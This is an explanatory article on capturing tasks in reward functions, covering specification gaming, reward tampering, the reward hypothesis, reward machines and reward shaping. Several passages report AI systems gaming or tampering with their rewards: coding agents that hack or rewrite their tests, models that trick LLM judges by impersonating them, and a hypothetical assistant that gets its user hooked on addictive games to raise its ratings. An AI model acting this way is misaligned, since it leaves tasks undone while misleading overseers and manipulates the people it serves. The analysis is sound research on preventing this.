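# Capturing an intended task in a reward function and preventing reward tampering

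## Background: intended tasks, reward functions and two ways they come apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward. Researchers have used it to build Go programs that beat the best human players, to control the plasma in fusion reactors and, more recently, to teach language models to write code and solve mathematical problems. The reward stands in for a task that someone has in mind, and that person hopes it will be high when the agent does the task and low when it does not.

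A reward function can fail to stand in for the intended task in two ways. It may describe a slightly different task from the one the person meant, so that the agent earns a high reward without doing what the person wanted. Or the agent may interfere with whatever produces the reward, such as a program, a sensor or a human judge, to raise the reward directly. Both failures leave the intended task undone despite a high reward, and people often use one name for both. But they have different causes, most of their remedies differ, and preventing one does not prevent the other.

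### How reinforcement learning works

The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). At each time step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state Sₜ, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The reward is always a single number, however complicated the states and actions are.

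One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. If it searches on a low battery, the battery runs flat with a fixed probability. A short table of such probabilities and rewards describes the whole problem.

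A problem in this form is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, together with a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

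The agent's way of behaving is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward in ten steps counts about 0.39 times as much as the same reward on the next step. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Many learning algorithms estimate the return that follows each action in each state and shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

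Even the discount rate is part of how a designer describes the task. Suppose a robot in a maze earns a reward of 1 for getting out and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. Its return is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour speed. The designer can fix this by discounting, or by giving the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. The chapter includes the faulty version as an exercise on whether the designer has communicated the goal.

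### Rocks and diamonds

Much of the theory uses gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves from cell to cell on a board. The running example of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, is a board with some rocks, a diamond and a marked goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from a neighbouring cell. At every time step the reward is

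Rₜ = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

The state is the position of the agent and of every object. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, without discounting, and the diamond reaches the goal area at step 6 and stays there. The agent then earns 1 on each step from 6 to 20, for a total of 15. If it also pushes a rock into the goal area at step 10, the rock cancels the diamond's reward from then on, and the total is 4. The best policy is therefore to deliver the diamond quickly and leave the rocks outside, which is what the person who set the task wants.

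In this plain version the reward is right and nothing on the board can alter it. Real tasks come with neither guarantee.

### One reward from start to finish

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, sketches the example of a household robot. The robot's owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. That is the *task concept*, and it includes requirements the owner would never think to mention, such as not breaking the mugs or throwing away the letters on the table. The *intended reward* would score every possible behaviour exactly as the task concept does. Usually nobody can give it to the robot, because nobody has it in a form that a machine could compute.

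An engineer can provide an *implemented reward function*. Here it might be a program that counts the loose objects in a camera image and returns the negative of that count, so that fewer visible objects mean more reward. The program's input is only the image, so it would not count a toy hidden under the sofa.

The program then returns a number, say −4, which is the *observed reward*, and the learning algorithm uses it to update the policy. If the robot pushes four toys under the sofa and the observed reward rises to 0, the update makes such pushing more likely. The update would have made putting the toys in their box more likely by the same amount, because it depends only on the observed reward.

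The camera, the program and the number are all part of the *reward process*, which is everything that produces the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues write that the process may also include a way for the user to update the reward function. If the owner can mark the robot's work as good or bad, and the engineer retrains the program on those marks, the owner's judgement is also part of the reward process.

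The training of language models follows the same chain. The model attempts a task set by a developer, and a *grader* scores the attempt. The grader can be a set of automated tests, a neural network trained on human judgements, or another language model. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the usual stand-ins: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. Nearly every reward used in practice is a *proxy reward*, a measurable reward that a designer uses in place of the intended one.

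### Three questions

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that draws on about 60 collected cases, ends with three questions that a designer has to answer.

To specify a task, a designer has to translate the human concept of it into a program, the reward function. When the implemented reward function disagrees with the task concept, the reward is *misspecified*. The article's examples include a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it and a boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race. In both, the designer had left out something that a person would take for granted.

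One problem is how designers can avoid mistaken assumptions about the domain, or else build agents that correct such assumptions instead of exploiting them. For example, a simulated robot that had to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's faulty physics allowed it. Similarly, the designer of a real traffic-routing system may assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable agent might find some. Designers usually don't write these assumptions down, because the details never occurred to them.

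In practice this question overlaps with the one about task concepts. Dharna and colleagues similarly divide their cases into exploits of the reward and exploits of the environment, because engineers usually rewrite the reward to repair the first kind and fix the environment to repair the second. They still call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. That seems right, since one could blame the sliding robot on the physics or on a reward for distance covered that didn't take its legs into account.

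Designers also need to avoid reward tampering. This problem arises because the reward function is implemented in the world, where an agent may be able to change it, however well it specifies the intended task.

### Why an agent might reach its own reward

In an MDP, the reward function is a mathematical object that no action can change. Sutton and Barto always treat the computation of the reward as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the corresponding premise the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward.

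It is safe to assume that an agent in a chess simulator cannot affect its reward function. The assumption is much less safe for an agent acting in the world, where, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, any specification has "a physical manifestation". For example, a reward function is a file on a computer, and a preference is a state of somebody's brain. Declaring the reward external to the agent does not help much, because whatever is outside the agent is part of the environment, which the agent's actions affect.

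REALab illustrates this with a simulated three-dimensional world that has no separate channel for rewards. An agent collects apples, and its reward exists only as the distance between two blocks in that world. The agent reads its reward from the blocks but can also push them. Moving one block falsifies the reading until the system next writes a value, while moving the other falsifies the current reading and all later ones.

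A system can also increase its reward by manipulating people instead of blocks. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. Similarly, the traffic system of Krakovna and colleagues could improve its ratings either by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. It is hard to distinguish serving a preference from shaping it.

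An agent may share a world with its reward process and still be unable to tamper with it. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That is no longer true of language models that act as agents on ordinary computers, with permission to run commands and edit files. Rogero reports that such agents often cheat, and that some hack the tests that check their work.

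### Gaming and tampering

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the reward as written without achieving what the designer intended, and without interfering with the reward process. In one example, several agents fought as a team in StarCraft II battles. The designers rewarded them for damage to enemy units, counting lost health and lost shields alike. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that grow back. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, whose account Dharna and colleagues print, the agents stopped finishing off Protoss units and instead repeatedly shot down their shields and let them recover. The damage was real and the program counted it correctly. But damage was only a proxy for winning, and a different reward would have removed the exploit.

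*Reward tampering* means gaining reward by inappropriately influencing the reward process itself. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, illustrate it with a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A hypothetical learning agent that found this sequence could redefine its own score. A more careful scoring rule would not prevent this, because the agent could overwrite that rule too.

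Surprising behavior is not a reliable sign of either problem. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished experts, but it was a better way to win, which is what its makers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped brick on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of novelty apart. The learning algorithm does the same thing in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the task concept.

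Papers use these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues use "reward hacking" as the general term, with gaming and tampering as two types of it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as a more troubling form of specification gaming, and compares it to an employee who breaks into the payroll system to add a zero to a salary. "Reward hacking" is now mostly used for both gaming and tampering. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. That includes a coding model that memorises the answers to its tests, which is gaming, and one that rewrites the tests to accept anything, which is tampering.

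The distinction between gaming and tampering is less clear when an agent leaves the reward function unchanged but exploits a weakness through its inputs. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. The reward function is intact and correctly rewards arrival, but the information it receives is false. They call this *input tampering* to distinguish it from *reward function tampering*, which alters the function or the feedback that updates it. However, they also call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", although they earlier defined tampering to exclude gaming.

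One test for tampering with a reward function's input is whether the agent has pushed the relationship between that input and the facts that matter outside the range the designer intended. A robot may turn its head, which changes what its camera shows, but holding a picture in front of the lens counts as tampering. The test works for cases like these, but it depends on the designer's intentions and cannot be more precise than they are.

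People can classify the same behaviour differently, as a small game called Tomato Watering shows. The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one cell on the board makes all of them look watered whether or not they are. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the game to several language models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41 on the real task. Çağatan and Zhao discuss such gaps as specification gaming, but by the test of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that uses the special cell is tampering with its inputs. The results show only that the observed reward exceeded performance on the real task. They don't establish that the model was pursuing the observed reward, because the prompts described neither the objective nor the reward.

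The same ambiguity arises when language models grade other language models. Hu and colleagues note that models trained against such judges have learned to trick the judges by impersonating them. The deception is in the work the judge reads, and the judge's code and weights are unchanged. An engineer could treat this as a flaw in the judge and fix it with better training, or as an attack on the judge's input and fix it by separating the submitted work from anything that could pass for a verdict.

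## Which tasks can be expressed as a reward function

Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that every task has a suitable reward function. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is false, some tasks have no correct reward function for a designer to find.

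As stated, the hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute because it doesn't specify what counts as a goal, what information the reward may depend on, or when a reward matches a goal. Researchers have since specified these details in several ways, and whether the hypothesis holds depends heavily on their choices.

### Three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who will maximize whatever reward she gives him. They ask whether she can always find a reward that makes him do the task. Alice knows Bob's environment, which has finitely many states and actions. Her reward must be Markov, which means that it depends only on Bob's latest step (the state, the action and the state that follows).

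They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must earn the same expected return, and every other policy must earn less.
- An ordering of policies, from better to worse. The expected returns must follow the same order.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

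An ordering of policies gives more information than the best policy alone. On a grid with a goal and a fire, the best policy is to go straight to the goal. If Bob knows only that, he can't tell that standing still is better than walking into the fire.

Abel and colleagues proved that for each of the three kinds, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### A two-state task with no reward

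A small example shows why. An agent alternates between a left room and a right room, and in each room it presses button 1 or button 2. The button it presses doesn't affect where it goes next. The task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. If (a, b) means pressing a in the left room and b in the right room, the acceptable policies are (1, 2) and (2, 1).

The return of (a, b) is a sum f(a) + g(b), where f(a) is all the discounted reward from the left room and g(b) is all the discounted reward from the right room. If the agent starts on the left, these are

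f(a) = r(left, a) × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) and g(b) = r(right, b) × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …).

For (1, 2) to beat (1, 1), we need f(1) + g(2) > f(1) + g(1), so g(2) > g(1). For (2, 1) to beat (2, 2), we need f(2) + g(1) > f(2) + g(2), so g(1) > g(2). These two conditions contradict each other, whatever the rewards and the discount rate. In this task, the correct button on the right depends on which button the agent presses on the left, but the reward for a button on the right cannot depend on that choice.

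If Alice doesn't mind which acceptable policy Bob learns, she can give a reward of 1 for button 1 on the left and for button 2 on the right, and Bob will learn (1, 2). More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can single out any one policy that picks a fixed action in each state. The designer gives 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others.

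But this requires the designer to know a good policy already, and people often use reinforcement learning because they don't. Skalse and Abate add that in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They therefore mostly treat a task as a complete ordering of policies. This standard is reasonable but demanding, which makes it easier to prove that a task is inexpressible.

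For some tasks, no Markov reward meets even the weaker standard of making exactly the right set of policies optimal. A Markov reward determines which actions are best in each state, and any policy that chooses only among those actions is optimal. So no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction", because policies that mix directions would also be optimal. A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

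### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight on each state-action pair is the expected number of times the policy uses it, with later uses discounted. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve many such inequalities together.

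When a task is given as a set of acceptable policies, the procedure compares them only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time, and these improvements can reach the acceptable set only through a neighbour. The program then looks for the rewards that maximize the gap between the acceptable policies and their neighbours. In the two-room task the largest possible gap is zero, so no reward function expresses the task.

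The procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. However, the input includes the policies that Alice lists, and that list can be very long. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ policies, or about a trillion. The procedure also requires that any number can be used as a reward. If Alice may use only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case.

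Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore occur beyond the two-room example. But people don't choose tasks at random, so the experiment doesn't establish how often a real designer would encounter one.

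### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a person's preferences instead of a list of policies. The preferences are over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The main theorem shows that a Markov reward, with a discount rate that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and each of the five excludes some goals.

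*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. This excludes goals that involve incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject both incomparable values and values that have no common measure.

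*Transitivity* excludes cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Independence* requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Many goals that include a constraint on an average violate this requirement. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while breaking at most one parcel a day on average. Under plan A, it makes 5 deliveries and breaks 1 parcel a day. Under plan B, it makes 10 and breaks 2, so the constraint forbids B and A is better. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each morning to decide whether to follow its plan or stay in the depot. B then averages 5 deliveries and 1 broken parcel, which the constraint allows, while A averages only 2.5 deliveries. B is now better, so mixing both plans equally with staying in the depot has reversed the preference.

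*Continuity* requires that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes absolute priorities. If C is a fatal accident and nothing can make up for even a tiny chance of it, every gamble with a chance of C is worse than B.

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same event before each of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the person's preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, the event's discount. So an event can weaken or cancel a preference, but never reverse it. The two-room task breaks this rule, because pressing button 1 on the left makes button 2 the better choice on the right, while pressing button 2 on the left makes it the worse one.

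These conditions apply to goals, not behaviour. Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can pursue a coherent goal badly.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show what kind of reward is needed if the continuity axiom is dropped. The reward becomes a list of numbers compared in order, so that the second number matters only if the first ones tie. If there is a single infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough. One tracks the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the other tracks the expected reward given that it is avoided. An agent with such a reward still has a policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state, whereas problems with constraints on averages may have no such policy.

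The drawback is that the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any amount of useful work. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known environment. So continuity is probably a smaller obstacle for designers than the theorem suggests.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

It can be hard to tell whether a given task satisfies the axioms. Skalse and Abate instead derive direct tests for three common classes of task.

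In a multi-objective task, the designer has several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to ranking policies by a fixed weighted sum of the returns. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) on two objectives, and the designer wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible. The third policy should rank first, but under any fixed weights its total is the average of the other two totals, so it cannot be higher than both. Apart from degenerate cases, the theorem also excludes strict priorities, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximizing one return subject to a minimum on another.

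Risk-averse tasks pose a similar problem. Most people would prefer $900,000 for certain to an even chance of $2 million. Economists model this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount rate is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, a designer cannot do the same by finding a new reward whose return is a curved function of the old return. The only changes that keep all trajectories in the same order are rescaling the return and adding a constant, and neither affects the attitude to risk. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward ignores. The result applies to rewards that must work for every conceivable trajectory, and in some environments a suitable reward exists.

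The third class is what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do and not only what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can express this task by identifying the states from which there is no way back and penalizing them. But no single reward expresses it in all environments, because those states differ between environments. Abel and colleagues found the same difficulty with tasks defined as sets of policies. Such a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This weakens the case for reward functions, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail beforehand, and reinforcement learning is largely meant for learning in unknown environments.

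### More memory and its price

Many of these impossibility results depend on what the state contains. In the two-room task, a designer can add the last button pressed to the state. The reward is then 1 when the agent presses a different button from last time, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies earn 1 on every step after the first, for a return of 9 at γ = 0.9, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) earn nothing. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same remedy for some risk-averse tasks, where the state must include the reward the agent has already received.

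Adding past presses to the state makes the learning problem larger. Remembering one press doubles the number of states, and remembering the last ten multiplies it by 1,024. The designer also has to know which facts about the past matter.

A more general remedy is to reward whole histories, an idea that also appears among the proposed defences against input tampering. The first four axioms are then enough, because they guarantee a utility for each history, and the reward for a step is the amount by which that step changes the utility. But computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past, and there are too many histories to learn about one at a time, since even twenty choices between two buttons can produce more than a million.

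*Reward machines* are a compromise between these two remedies. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe them as finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. The machine tracks the agent's progress and determines the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent on a grid that must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. The agent earns 1 for arriving at the office with coffee and 0 otherwise, so its position alone cannot determine the reward.

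A reward machine for this task needs three states: "no coffee", "has coffee" and "done". At each step, a labelling function detects relevant events, such as reaching the coffee machine or the office. Reaching the coffee machine moves the reward machine from "no coffee" to "has coffee" and gives no reward. Reaching the office after that moves it to "done" and gives a reward of 1. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, the reward machine stays in "no coffee". The agent chooses its actions based on both its position and the reward machine's state, and the reward is Markov again over these pairs. The learning problem has at most three times as many states as the grid, however long the agent takes. Toro Icarte and Klassen also found that agents learn faster when they can use the reward machine's structure.

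Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but they have a fixed number of states, so they cannot count without limit. For example, no reward machine can check that an agent has returned exactly as many cups as it took if there is no upper bound on the number of cups. A reward machine also needs labels for the relevant events, and the usual setup, as described in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), assumes that the agent can detect those events. If a detector mistakes tea for coffee, the machine will reward the wrong drink. Somebody also has to design the machine, although *RM-VLM* (2026) aims to build one from a description of the task in ordinary language.

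Another option is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that pick a fixed action in each state, some collection of Markov rewards characterizes that set. In the two-room task, one reward could count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2, and each would have a suitable minimum. The paper gives no algorithm for checking whether a given collection would work.

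*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and shows, for every pair, whether one can express everything the other can. For example, reward machines and a logic for statements about time can each express tasks that the other cannot. The most expressive options are probably too hard to optimize in general. One of them can need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 576 rewards for a grid of 12 cells with 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no option is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current methods.

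*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on the past. One axiom requires consistency over time, so that a person who will prefer a plan tomorrow, whatever happens in between, must also prefer it today. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares ways of representing goals by what they can express and how easily an agent can compute with them. Markov rewards are popular in large part because an agent can easily work out the value of a long plan from the values of its parts. It is still an open question which other axioms would suit goals.

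### Rewards that exist but that nobody can write

If the owner of the household robot has preferences that satisfy all five axioms, a correct Markov reward exists, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing it. But the algorithm needs the owner's preferences as input, just as the procedure of Abel and colleagues needs the acceptable policies. Either input would have to include requirements that the owner would never think to mention. Even the criteria that the owner does think of are hard to quantify. Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of deciding how much to penalize a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

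*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose true reward function exists but is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy.

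## Writing a reward function by hand

The most direct way to give an agent a task is to write its reward function as a short program. The engineer has to name every criterion that matters and find a way to measure it. If the program omits a criterion, the engineer may not notice until an agent trains on it.

### Stacking a Lego brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Agents made no progress with the obvious reward, 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks and so has almost no reward to learn from. The researchers added smaller rewards for earlier steps, such as 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping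 it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could only be there if the arm was holding it.

While designing these rewards, the researchers at one point used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. In Krakovna and colleagues' slightly different account, the agent earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick, and turning the brick upside down raises that face. They attribute the flip to a failure to describe the finished stack, whereas the original paper attributes it to the reward for an intermediate step.

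In either version, height alone is too weak a criterion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification:

- The bottom face of the red brick is high off the table.
- Its top face is above its bottom face, so the brick is the right way up.
- Its bottom face lines up with the top face of the blue brick.

A person would also take for granted that the bricks lock together, the stack stays up after the arm lets go, and the blue brick stays on the table.

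Popov and colleagues saw two other failures. One agent learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

They also did without the extra rewards by starting each attempt at a random point in a successful run by a previously trained controller. The arm was then often close to finishing, so the plain reward of 1 for a stack was enough, and every agent learned the task within a million time steps. However, this method requires a person or program that can already do the task.

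### Rewards for steps along the way

Adding rewards for progress towards a goal is called *reward shaping*. It makes learning faster, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

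Suppose, for example, that each target is worth 10 points, the course has 20 targets, and finishing takes 100 seconds and earns a bonus of 50. A boat that races properly scores 20 × 10 + 50 = 250. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every 10 seconds, a boat that circles there for 100 seconds scores 300. Raising the bonus to 150 would make finishing worth 350, which beats 300, but if the game allowed 200 seconds, circling would earn 600. To make finishing the better strategy, its total score has to exceed the most the agent could collect by not finishing.

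Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the mistake with a simple example. A bicycle moves through four positions on the way to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back again. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported the same problem in 1998 with a more realistic bicycle task. They rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

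### Shaping that keeps the best policy

The bicycle's designer can fix the reward by taking back 3 for every move away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this idea. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

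F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount rate. To see what this adds to the return, take an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After n steps the sum is

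γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

For the bicycle, where γ is 1, the four positions can have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal can also have potential 9. A move forward from the first position then earns −1 + 3 = 2, and the move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back now earns −2 in total, the same as without shaping. Shaping adds 9 in total to every route from the first position to the goal, whatever its length.

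Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state. If training instead stops at a fixed time, the term Φ(sₙ) can differ between policies because agents can end in states with different potentials. An agent can then gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change, apart from multiplying the original reward by a positive constant, is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterized every change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

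The theorem doesn't guarantee that the original reward is right. If the original reward in CoastRunners is the game's score, potential-based shaping will preserve the circling.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. The potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state. The ideal guess is the return that the best policy would earn from that state, but a designer who knew this would already have solved the task. If the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

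In practice, the guarantee has had limited influence. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The robot learned only slightly faster, although the results depended less on how the designer scaled the rewards. The paper notes that most successful applications in robotics have used simpler shaping without the guarantee.

### False assumptions about the environment

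A reward can also fail because the designer is wrong about the environment. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by Code Bullet. Rewarding a robot for the distance it covers is a reasonable way to teach walking if it can't cover distance any other way, but this robot could slide. Similarly, the 3 cm rule for grasping worked only as long as the robot couldn't satisfy it without grasping.

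An engineer could fix the bug in the simulator, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the designer's simplified picture of the environment. The agent found a place where that picture was wrong. As tasks become more complex, designers have more details to overlook. For example, finishing position is a good measure of racing only if every car stays on the track. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), some of the agents trained to race in Gran Turismo 7 gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

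### How experts write rewards

Two studies of reward designers suggest that such mistakes are common. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design rewards for a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty.

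In this world, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward function gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

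Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping. Only 47% submitted a reward whose best policy did the task in every layout. The rest had written a reward for a different task, often without noticing, because 83% of all submissions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners.

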